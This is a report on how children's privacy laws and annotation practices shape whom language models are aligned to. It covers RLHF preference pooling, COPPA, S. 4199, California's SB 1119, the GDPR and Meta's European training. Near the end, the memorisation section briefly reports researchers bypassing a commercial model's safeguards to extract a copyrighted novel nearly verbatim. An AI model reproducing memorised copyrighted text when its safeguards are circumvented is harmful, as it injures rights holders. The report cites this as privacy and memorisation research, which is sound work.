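# How data protection rules for minors shape whom AI models are aligned to

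## How a model comes to fit some people better than others

Data protection rules for minors limit what data organisations may collect about people under 18 and how they may use it. Some set a lower age limit, such as COPPA, the US federal children's privacy law, which covers only children under 13. These rules matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the models learn their behaviour from text people wrote, answers people rated and sometimes conversations people had with earlier versions. A law that keeps children's data out of this material protects their privacy, but it may also leave the model fitted better to adults than to children.

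Researchers use "alignment" to mean the work of making a model behave as people want, but the term doesn't specify which people. In this report, alignment to a population means how closely a model's behaviour matches that group's needs, abilities and judgements. Whether a model can be aligned to children depends a good deal on which stages of training include them.

### Where people enter the training

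Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next words in a very large body of human text. That text almost certainly includes writing by minors, since teenagers post on the same public forums and social networks that developers copy. Pictures of minors are also in the data used to train image models. Fortune (2024) reported that a researcher investigating realistic sexual deepfakes of Brazilian girls traced the realism to a training dataset. But a teenager's forum post rarely states the writer's age, so the model can learn how a 13-year-old differs from a 30-year-old only from context.

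Researchers have little language data that they know comes from children's lives. One of the main sources is BabyView, a set of video recordings of children aged 6 to 36 months. The pooled transcripts used in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) came to 4.67 million words, while a young child hears tens of millions. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that language models need many orders of magnitude more words than a child does before they become useful. In those experiments, models trained on the BabyView transcripts improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but did worse on word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. For now, anyone building a capable model for children has to start from one pretrained mostly on adults' writing.

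*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a pretrained model as tending to reproduce whatever patterns its training text contained, including harmful ones. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, a later round of training on smaller, chosen data. They often begin with example answers, which hired people write and the model learns to imitate. Minors are mostly absent from this group because the work is paid. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes OpenAI's annotators, the people who write or judge such material, as mostly aged 25 to 34, and half of them as Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

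Developers usually collect preference data next. An annotator sees two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Written rules exclude minors from this stage. Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, accepts only people over 18 and forbids studies with children as participants, even if a parent consents.

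The same is true of the best-known public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, checked that all of them were over 18, and had them talk to 21 language models. The British and American samples match the census by age, ethnicity and gender, but only among adults. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer and larger dataset from Meta, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries and subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang, Milli and colleagues count just 115 annotators for HH, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic that has no such balancing.

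Some minors appear to label data despite the age limit. WIRED reported an informal poll of 96 people who label data on a platform called UHRS, in which about a fifth said they were under 18. It also reported that one man in Lahore had started at 16. The poll's respondents were volunteers in a Telegram group, so it is a poor estimate of how many labellers are minors. Teenagers who get past the age limit are presumably recorded as adults, so nobody can tell afterwards which judgements were theirs.

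Adults do the judging even when a test is about children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) introduces KIDBench, a test of how safely models answer children. An expecting parent, a parent and a non-parent judged overall preference. Adults also decided whether a simulated child's follow-up questions were plausible for ages 7 to 11.

Feedback from live use is different because the users probably include many minors. Companies show users two answers and ask which they prefer, then use the choices to help train the next reward model, which scores answers. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) surveyed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and found that 90% of the children had used ChatGPT. The parents were regulars on an online survey platform, so the families may use digital technology more than most. Whether such children's choices are used in training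 depends on the law, company policy and whether the company knows their age. Outsiders can seldom check. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists who supplies preference data, through paid work and consumer use, as an open question in the field.

Testing a finished model also shapes its behaviour, because developers fix the problems that tests reveal. Tests about young people have become more common. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which covers ages 13 to 17, used 106 scenarios prepared with clinicians' input to generate 32,555 conversations across 18 chatbots. Tests of this kind use fictional teenagers. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite an earlier review which found that researchers often define young people's safety more by adults' views and technical signals than by young people's own experiences.

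### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose that the rules changed and children's judgements entered the preference data. How much would the model change? The answer depends on how developers turn choices into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

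P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person picks A is one half. If A's score is about 1.39 higher, the chance is 80%. Developers use the formula in reverse, starting from people's choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most likely. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model.

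Now take a question that both adults and children ask, say why the sky is blue, with a detailed answer A and a short answer B. Adults prefer A 80% of the time and children 30%. The figures are hypothetical, though the disagreement is an ordinary one: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the detailed answer that another user finds too wordy as an example of a case with no single correct preference. If children supply a share s of the comparisons, the pooled preference for A is

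0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s = 0.8 − 0.5s

A wins 80% of comparisons when none come from children. When one in five comes from a child, A wins 70%, and its lead in score shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.85. A stays ahead until the children's share, s, exceeds 0.6. People under 18 make up less than a third of the world's population, so a dataset that mirrored humanity would still favor A, the detailed answer. The higher-scoring answer wins for everyone, so children get A below that threshold even though they would pick B 70% of the time. Above it, adults get B despite usually preferring A.

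The last step of training can make matters worse for the minority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the trained model's odds of giving A over B are its starting odds multiplied by exp(β(r(A) − r(B))). Here r is an answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the starting odds are even and a fifth of the data comes from children, the model gives A 70% of the time at β = 1, which matches the pooled preference, and almost 99% of the time at β = 5. Many developers remove disagreement even earlier, as Halpern and colleagues note, by keeping only the majority verdict on each pair, so a 70–30 split goes into training as if everyone had agreed.

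*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as an annotator's age. It proves that whenever a developer fits one set of scores to such data, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by their average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot for high school students. Most of the students come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but deprives the poorer ones of advice they badly need.

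A score that depends on who is asking would help the children in the sky example. Suppose a fifth of users are children, and the model now gives answer A to adults and answer B to children. The share of times that a user gets the preferred answer rises from 70% to 78% overall, and from 30% to 70% among children. A developer who watched only the average would see a modest improvement and could easily miss the much larger one among children.

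Adding some children's data is not enough to fit a model to children. The developer must also know which comparisons came from children, and the model must be told, or infer, that the user is a child. Both require information about age, which is personal data when it can be linked to a user. Even that information is not enough, since *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) found that models told the user is a teenager still often recommend unsuitable films and series.

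Annotators can also choose only among the answers they are shown, which a language model normally writes. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained none that reflected traditional values, or none that put security first, although many people prefer such answers. Training on sets like these barely moved models towards the missing values. When the researchers instead asked a model for four deliberately different answers, models fine-tuned on those sets beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The researchers did not study children, but the same logic applies to ten-year-olds, who cannot choose an answer written for their age if none is offered.

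### What "aligned to children" could mean

The sky example treats alignment to children as satisfying their choices, which is perhaps not what most people mean by it. Alignment could also mean doing what is good for children, or doing what their parents want. The three often coincide. When they don't, more data from children moves the model towards what children choose, and possibly away from what is good for them or what their parents want.

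Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gap is real. The children and parents in their study read two versions of a chat about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal ("I'm always here to listen to you"). In the other, it was kind but informational, and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Excluding those who were unsure or wanted neither, 66.8% of children preferred the warm style, compared with 53.4% of parents choosing for their child. The informational style was preferred by 13.8% of children and 28.8% of parents. Most parents also chose the warm version, so the two groups differed in degree.

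Children who preferred the warm style had, on average, poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, though not significantly more depression. The children rated the warm chatbot as more human-like, likeable, trustworthy and emotionally close, but not as significantly more helpful. A developer who trained on these choices would get a warmer chatbot, and demand for it would be strongest among the children whom the researchers consider most at risk of relying on it. The study can't show whether that would harm them, because it had participants read only one short transcript in each style and did not follow them afterwards. The warm style might help an isolated child, but counting preferences would not show whether it helps or harms.

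Recorded choices may also be an unreliable guide to anyone's preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot when they have no settled view. In the data they examined, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Children's judgements are probably not much steadier, though this is a guess. One response is to still collect children's choices, but to treat them as evidence of what children understand and find useful, and to weigh that evidence alongside learning and wellbeing rather than let it decide the matter.

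### Whose views the models reflect

Several research groups have tried to measure whom existing models fit. The modern line of work began with Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they put questions from US opinion polls to language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They found substantial differences, as *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) recounts. The youngest age group in the poll data is 18 to 29. A year later, PRISM added people's ratings of live conversations.

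Later results on age conflict. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, compared six models with the World Values Survey, a global poll, and found that the models' values were generally closer to those of younger adults. Newer models in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) leaned slightly the same way on the US poll questions, with an average alignment score of 85.1 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those over 65. But Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people recruited through Prolific what quantities would be reasonable in legal settings, and the models' answers tended to match those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The researchers call this suggestive and want more work before anyone relies on it. Most likely, the age group that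 models match best depends on the questions asked.

Differences along other lines look larger or more consistent. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that models agree more closely with opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English-language answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied seven openly available reward models, which are used in training. These varied a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst served was much the same across models, especially for age groups. This suggests that the bias comes partly from shared data or methods, in which case switching to another company's model may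 not remove it.

Prompting a model to reflect a particular group's views has had mixed results. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that prompting in a country's own language usually brought answers closer to local opinion. Elle found no evidence that prompting could steer reward models away from their leanings. When Liu and colleagues added an age range to the prompt, ChatGPT's answers came no closer to that age group in eight of thirteen value categories.

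None of these studies reports how well models match the views of minors. The data from Liu and colleagues and the US polls that Elle used start at age 18, and Prolific's rule kept minors out of the study by Patel and colleagues. Only adults answered that study's questions about how many hours a 12-year-old can reasonably stay home alone and how many new partners a divorced parent may introduce to a 10-year-old in a year. The trend among adults doesn't show that a model which leans towards 20-year-olds suits 12-year-olds even better. Most of these surveys also cover opinions on politics and religion, which are a poor guide to whether a child can follow an explanation.

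Researchers also cannot fill the gap by having a model answer as a child would. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* describes earlier work in which simulated answers came close to real survey averages, but the links between people's characteristics and their answers were often wrong, sometimes running in the opposite direction. Researchers caught those errors because they could compare the simulated answers with those of real adults.

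## What the law lets developers do with minors' data

Developers may want real children's answers to train a model or to check how well it imitates a child. Whether the law allows this depends on the stage of training. Developers use scraped web pages for pretraining, and they use conversations and users' ratings mostly for fine-tuning and preference data. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules now in force before chatbots became popular. These rules rarely mention training AI models, so lawyers have to work out how general words such as "necessary" and "integral" apply to it.

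### COPPA and its 2025 amendments

Congress passed COPPA in 1998. The law applies to websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and to any other service whose operator actually knows that it is collecting a child's personal information. Before collecting, using or disclosing that information, the operator must notify the parents and get verifiable parental consent. The method of getting consent must be reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. Parents can later inspect the information, require the operator to delete it, and refuse further use.

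The Federal Trade Commission (2025), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule under the law and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Under one amendment, an operator needs separate parental consent before it shares a child's information with another company, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. In its commentary, the Commission says that disclosing children's information to train or develop AI is not integral. The text of the rule doesn't mention AI, so a court could in principle disagree.

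The new requirement of separate consent applies to AI training on children's data only when the data is disclosed to a third party, though much commentary describes it as covering all such training. Suppose a company runs a maths tutor for children aged 8 to 12 on another firm's language model. The tutor has to send each child's question to that firm to get an answer, and the parent's general consent covers this. If the firm also wants to keep the questions to train its next model, the tutoring company needs the separate consent. But if the tutoring company fine-tunes its own model on the questions, it discloses nothing to a third party, so the new requirement does not apply.

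Training on data that a company collected itself falls under COPPA's older rules on consent, purpose and retention. The company must tell parents about the training, but it can ask for one consent that covers both the tutoring and the training. A parent who objects only to the training can refuse further use of the child's information, though the company may then end the child's access. COPPA forbids operators from demanding more information than an activity reasonably needs, but this does little to help such a parent because a tutor needs the child's questions anyway.

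The limit on retention is tighter. A company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it was collected for. Amazon faced a federal complaint in 2023 for keeping children's Alexa recordings too long. The 2025 amendments rule out keeping the information indefinitely, and they require a written policy that states the purpose, the business need and a time for deletion. A developer therefore can't stockpile children's conversations for possible use in a future model. But a developer could still name training as a purpose, fine-tune a model within the stated period and then delete the conversations.

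Deleting the conversations does not remove what the model learned from them, and the rule does not settle whether a lawfully trained model can stay in use after a parent asks for deletion. But in a 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, the Commission required the app's owner to destroy algorithms built on data collected unlawfully, without parents' consent.

An exception for audio files lets a company answer a child's spoken question without parental consent. The company may use the recording only to respond to that request, may not disclose it, and must delete it immediately afterwards. The exception doesn't allow training, which is a different purpose and requires the developer to store recordings and process them in bulk. If the maker of a voice assistant or talking toy relies on the exception and later wants to train on children's recordings, it must get their parents'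 consent.

The Commission proposed letting schools authorise the collection of pupils' data in place of parents, but held off on finalising the rule because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own privacy regulations. Under the Commission's existing guidance, a school can consent for parents only where the company uses the data for education and for no other commercial purpose. Training a general commercial model on pupils' conversations would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

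COPPA has much less effect on pretraining, because the rule covers information that an operator collects online from children. In discussing age checks, the Commission notes that information from another source, such as a reliable third-party platform, does not count as collected from the child. By the same reasoning, a developer that copies an 11-year-old's forum post from a web archive is probably not collecting it from the child, although the Commission wasn't discussing scraping in that passage. COPPA also does not protect teenagers. A general chatbot with a minimum age of 13 may fall outside the law unless its operator learns that a particular user is younger.

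### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) would go further by raising the age to 18 and restricting training directly, but it is still a bill. Markey introduced it in March 2026, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on 5 August, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), still listed that vote as the latest action in late August.

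The committee adopted a substitute text from Markey and four amendments by other senators. The substitute, available as the US Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, does not include those amendments, so some details have changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, reports in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee removed parents' right to sue. EPIC still lists the limits on training among the bill's protections, which suggests that they survived.

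Accounts conflict on whether the bill still includes a 30-day cap on chatbot memory. LaCasse's *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* reports a 15–13 vote to remove the cap, while Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) says it survived. The committee's record lists a Cruz amendment as adopted, which fits LaCasse's account better.

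The training ban in section 5(c) of the substitute applies to a "deployer", meaning anyone who owns, operates or offers a chatbot to users. A deployer that knows a user is under 18 may not process that minor's personal data to train an algorithm, or transfer the data to someone else for training. The definition of an algorithm is broad enough to include a language model, a reward model or a filter that screens messages. The ban therefore covers fine-tuning and preference data, including a known minor's choice between two answers, if the deployer can link that choice to the child or the child's device.

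Unlike COPPA, S. 4199 has no consent exception for training. A parent may agree to a longer chatbot memory, but neither parent nor child can agree to let a company train on the child's conversations. The ban might even cover a study in which a company, with consent, pays teenagers to compare its chatbot's answers, since those teenagers could count as users, though the drafters probably had ordinary customers in mind. Today it is mostly the recruitment platforms' own age limits, not privacy law, that keep minors out of paid annotation, and the bill could add a legal barrier.

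The bill's definition of personal data leaves out most publicly available information, which includes anything on a website that any member of the public can log into. A 14-year-old's post on an open forum counts as publicly available, but a post on an account that was private by default or that the teenager restricted to friends does not. The exemption also does not cover biometric information or intimate images known to be non-consensual. Otherwise, developers could keep scraping minors' public writing for pretraining.

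The ban has an exception for safety, which lets a deployer use a known minor's data for "testing and identifying risks of harm to users" or for addressing the risks it identifies. Because the ban covers training, the exception appears to permit training for safety. If a company finds that its chatbot responds badly when 15-year-olds hint at self-harm, it could fine-tune the model on those conversations. But if 12-year-olds give up halfway through the chatbot's explanation of fractions, the company could not use their conversations to write a better one, unless a confusing explanation counts as harm. The bill doesn't define harm, so a company could argue that it does, though that would be an odd reading of a privacy law.

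Section 5(d) is stricter than the training ban, though it has had less attention. It bars a deployer from processing what a known minor types into the chatbot for any purpose except answering that minor and dealing with risks of harm. On a plain reading, a company could not even search its records to count how many 12-year-olds gave up on fractions. It is less clear whether the company could do so after removing names and account details, because Section 5(d) covers all input, personal or not, but the bill defines "process" only in relation to personal data.

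Supporters of the bill regard the exception as sufficient. EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), sent to the committee, argues that children should not have to give up intimate conversations to improve a commercial product. It describes the exception as covering data use necessary for safety. The US Senate text is a little looser, since it requires only that safety be the "express purpose". It also refers to harm to "users", so a company could apparently use a teenager's conversations to make the chatbot safer for adults.

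The bill's restrictions apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. A company counts as knowing if a reasonable person would have concluded it from the circumstances, but the bill does not require companies to check ages or to collect age information they don't already collect. Conversations with unrecognised minors would stay in the training data, and the company would treat them as adults' conversations.

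In the earlier sky example, children made a fifth of the comparisons, and the pooled preference for the detailed answer was 70%. If the company recognises three-quarters of the children and removes their choices, 80 comparisons from adults and 5 from children remain out of every 100. Children's share falls to about 6%, and the pooled preference rises to 77%.

The detailed answer wins both before and after the ban, so the ban changes little in a model that gives everyone the same answer. It matters more for a developer who wants to give children a different answer, because the bill removes the comparisons that the developer knows came from children.

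The bill would authorise $50 million a year from 2027 to 2030 for federal research on technology and young people's health and development. It would add chatbots to the subjects this research covers and put questions about chatbot use into national health surveys. The research could show whether chatbots help or harm minors, but it wouldn't supply the thousands of rated answers that developers use in fine-tuning.

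*US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed its own package for young internet users by 267 to 117 in June. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, planned to seek a full Senate vote and keep negotiating with the House. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposes the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the association objects to vague federal mandates and would leave the matter mainly to parents.

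### California's SB 1119

States have moved faster than Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year, including a Michigan bill with training restrictions that has passed one chamber. California has gone furthest of the states considered here. Its governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It protects everyone under 18, and its data rules take effect on 1 July 2027.

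The main data clause is section 21813(a)(2)(B), which a copy of the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out. An operator may not use or share personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot beyond what is necessary for three purposes:

- to "provide or maintain a product or service requested by the child user"
- to protect users' safety, security or the integrity of the service
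- to comply with the law or defend legal claims

The clause doesn't mention training, so whether it permits training depends on what these purposes include. The stricter reading, that it doesn't permit training, seems better, though no court has ruled on it. The clause covers maintaining a service, not improving it, and the use must be necessary. A chatbot can answer a child's question today without training on that child's conversation from yesterday. A company could still argue that retraining is maintenance because a model that never learns from its users goes out of date, and this argument has some force for a product the company updates every few months.

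Training for safety is more clearly allowed, because the second purpose covers it fairly directly. The outcome would probably resemble that of S. 4199, with companies free to use children's conversations to reduce harm but with a weak legal argument for using them to make the model more helpful. SB 1119 may allow more use of data that no longer identifies anyone, because it takes its definition of personal information from California's general privacy law, which excludes such data. The bill does not affect scraped text, because the clause covers only information gathered through the chatbot.

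Operators have a strong incentive to be cautious because a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court held that training on the conversations of 100,000 children was a negligent violation, the penalty could reach $500 million. Families can sue over some other parts of the law but not over this clause, so its meaning will stay unsettled until a prosecutor brings a case.

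SB 1119 also differs from the federal bill on age. An operator must either determine users' ages by methods from other California laws or give all users the protections meant for children, including the data clause. An operator that doesn't check ages would then face the same doubts about training on adults' conversations as about training on children's. An operator could instead exclude children, which would also keep their conversations out of its data. By 2028, and every two years after that, operators that admit children must test their safety features on representative samples of children and parents. This requirement covers whether people can find and use the controls, but not the quality of the chatbot's answers.

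### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, including public data. It has no ban on training with children's data and no exception for safety. Developers who train models mostly rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). A developer must have a lawful interest in the use, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Under the article, this weighing calls for particular care when those people are children.

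In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted an opinion on how the legitimate interest test applies to AI models. The Board accepted that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, but it left individual cases to the national regulators. Regulators should consider what people could reasonably expect when they shared their data, and whether the developer took protective steps, such as leaving out certain sources or letting people opt out. The Board also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can go as far as ordering it to erase the model.

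This affects pretraining in a way the American rules do not. A 13-year-old's public post is still personal data if it can be traced to the writer, and the writer's age counts against using it. A developer scraping billions of pages seldom knows which writers are 13. The easiest precaution is to drop whole sources that children use heavily, which would also remove much of the text from which a model could learn how children write.

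Consent is the main alternative basis, and Article 8 sets the age at which a child can give it to an online service. Article 8 does not apply when a company relies on legitimate interests. The default age is 16, but member states may set it as low as 13. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise the consent. A 16-year-old in Germany, which kept the default, could therefore agree to training on her own conversations, while an American of the same age could not do so under S. 4199, even with her parents' support.

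Intimate conversations are harder to use because Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sexuality and religion. A company that wants to train on private conversations about these subjects will usually need explicit consent. That includes a teenager's messages about an eating disorder, which a developer would want when making a chatbot safer for teenagers. S. 4199 would permit that use without consent. Under the GDPR, a safety purpose counts in the developer's favor when interests are weighed, but it doesn't remove the need for consent under Article 9.

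In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The proposal keeps the GDPR's special mention of children. It would make the legal basis more certain for adults' data but leave the weighing of interests for children's data much as it is.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and it lets children consent to online services using their data from age 13. It also has the Children's Code, a set of 15 standards from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The code covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if those services are aimed at adults. Courts and the regulator must take the code into account, although breaching it is not in itself an offence.

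The code's standard on data minimisation is the most relevant to training. A service should collect and keep only the data it needs for the parts that a child is "actively and knowingly" using, and should give children separate choices about each part. A child who asks a chatbot for help with homework is knowingly using that feature, but few would say the child is knowingly helping to build the next model. Other standards make the child's best interests a primary consideration and require a compelling reason for sharing a child's data. A company could argue that a model which understands children is in their interests, but it would have to make that case for the particular use.

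In February 2026, a change under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave part of this approach a firmer basis in statute. When designing how they handle data, services that children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support them, and take account of their different needs at different ages. The words "support" and "needs" give developers some basis for learning from children in order to serve them, but the duty doesn't create a new right to use children's data.

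### Meta's adults-only training in Europe

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest example of a company setting an age cutoff under these rules. In 2024 it told European users that it would train its AI models on their public posts, relying on legitimate interests. It paused the plan that June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta resumed in the UK that autumn and began training on EU users' data in May 2025. It used adults' public posts and comments and people's exchanges with its Meta AI assistant, and offered a form people could use to object. It excluded private messages between friends and public posts from accounts of people under 18.

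Meta's model developers therefore had a large body of recent European writing from which the company had removed posts by known minors. It probably still includes some teenagers' posts, because those who registered with a false birth date count as adults. Adults also write about children and post pictures of them, so a model trained on this data learns about European teenagers largely from what their parents, teachers and relatives have posted.

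It is not certain how far the law caused this. Meta's plan already excluded accounts of people under 18 before the company paused it, so regulators did not impose that limit during the pause. Meta also told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that it excluded minors' accounts in Australia, where the GDPR does not apply. It could not tell the inquiry whether it used posts that adults had made as teenagers.

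The legal test is the best evidence of the law's influence. Article 6(1)(f) weighs a company's interests against those of the people whose data it uses, and children's interests count heavily. Excluding children's accounts therefore made Meta's case easier, and Meta gave up little because it has so many adult users. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training. Other companies that rely on legitimate interests have the same reason to leave out minors' data, even though no European rule forbids using it.

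### The rules compared

The table is current as of December 2026. S. 4199 is a bill, and the data rules in SB 1119 are not yet in effect.

| Rule | Age | Training stage affected | Exceptions and permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA: disclosure to another company for training | Under 13 | Mainly fine-tuning and preference data | Allowed with separate parental consent |
| COPPA: a company's own training | Under 13 | Mainly fine-tuning and preference data; probably not scraped pretraining text | Allowed with general parental consent, within limits on purpose and retention |
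| COPPA: voice recordings collected without consent | Under 13 | Any training on the recordings | None for training; the company must delete the recording after responding |
| S. 4199 (bill) | Under 18, if the company knows | Fine-tuning and preference data from chatbot users | Most public information; finding and reducing harm; no consent route |
| California SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Under 18, or all users if the operator does not determine age | Fine-tuning and preference data from companion chatbots, though the clause does not mention training | Safety and security; providing or maintaining the service; legal duties |
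| EU GDPR | Under 18 for the weighing of interests; 13 to 16 for a child's own consent, depending on the country | All stages that use personal data, including pretraining | Legitimate interests, if the child's interests do not outweigh them; valid consent |
| UK GDPR and Children's Code | Under 18 for the code; 13 for a child's own consent | All stages that use personal data, with the code bearing most on data from a service's own users | As in the EU, but the company must also consider the child's best interests and collect as little as possible |

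## The case for keeping minors' data out of training

Meta chose to leave known minors out of its European training data, and some people in American politics want the law to require the same of every chatbot company. They include Senator Markey, the campaign group EPIC and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officials who acted against Amazon in 2023 over children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa.

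Senator Markey worries that chatbots can collect "a kid's deepest thoughts, feelings, and fears" and use them to keep the child coming back. "You wouldn't let a stranger do that to your child," he said in his office's announcement of his bill (2026). When the bill passed its committee, EPIC said, "Minors' privacy must come before AI companies' profits." Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC during the Alexa case, warned in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2025) that wider use of AI gives companies another reason to harvest and keep children's data.

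Their combined argument is roughly that companies should leave children's conversations with chatbots out of training data. Children tell chatbots things they would tell few people. A model trained on those conversations may memorise some of them, and nobody can reliably remove them afterwards. The child can't judge what that might mean decades later, and most of the gain goes to the company, which could make its chatbot good for children by other means. Even a small chance of a leak for each child may be too much if the harm is permanent and the company could have avoided it.

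### What children tell chatbots

The letter that EPIC and other groups sent to the Senate committee relies on a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, which also signed the letter. In the survey, 86% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI. Of those, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all children in that age range. A quarter of the children who had discussed such things with AI said that it sometimes understands them better than most people do. The letter gives no figure for adults, who also confide in chatbots, so it doesn't show that children disclose sensitive things more than adults do.

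Much of what Markey describes can happen without training. A chatbot can use a child's old messages through its memory feature, which S. 4199 restricts separately. Training adds a different danger because it can change how the chatbot responds to every user, for example by making it adopt the warmer style that most children in the study by Kim and colleagues preferred.

Most of the young users in the survey had not discussed their feelings or problems with AI, so a company could exclude only the sensitive conversations and train on the rest. Unlike a complete ban, this narrower rule would require a person or a program to read every conversation in order to sort it, and a chat about fractions can turn into one about a frightening parent.

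S. 4199's ban has a safety exception, under which some of the most sensitive conversations, such as those about self-harm, would be among the most likely to be used in training. The concern about memorisation applies fully to these conversations.

### How much models memorise

A model has memorised a passage when having it in the training data leads the model to give that exact passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four commercial models in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% without any bypass, but GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4.0%. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most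 attempts produced 10% of the text or less.

A child's message is much harder to extract from a model than a passage from a famous novel. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes earlier work in which memorisation rose with the size of the model, the number of times a passage was repeated in training, and the amount of surrounding text in the prompt. Popular books are copied and quoted all over the web, while a private conversation probably appears once, and a stranger wouldn't know its opening words to use in a prompt.

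Other evidence is less reassuring. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites a finding that models are more likely to memorise data from late in training, which is when a company would normally add users' conversations. It also reports far higher memorisation rates when researchers count outputs that are close in meaning to a training example, not only those that match its wording. The privacy risk depends on the content. A reworded account of a parent's illness could identify a family if it kept the school's name, unlike a reworded question about fractions.

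Researchers can also mistake a model's correct guess for memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an openly documented model the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens, or word pieces, exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages in its training data, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages outside that data, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. Studies that count such short matches can therefore overstate how much models memorize.

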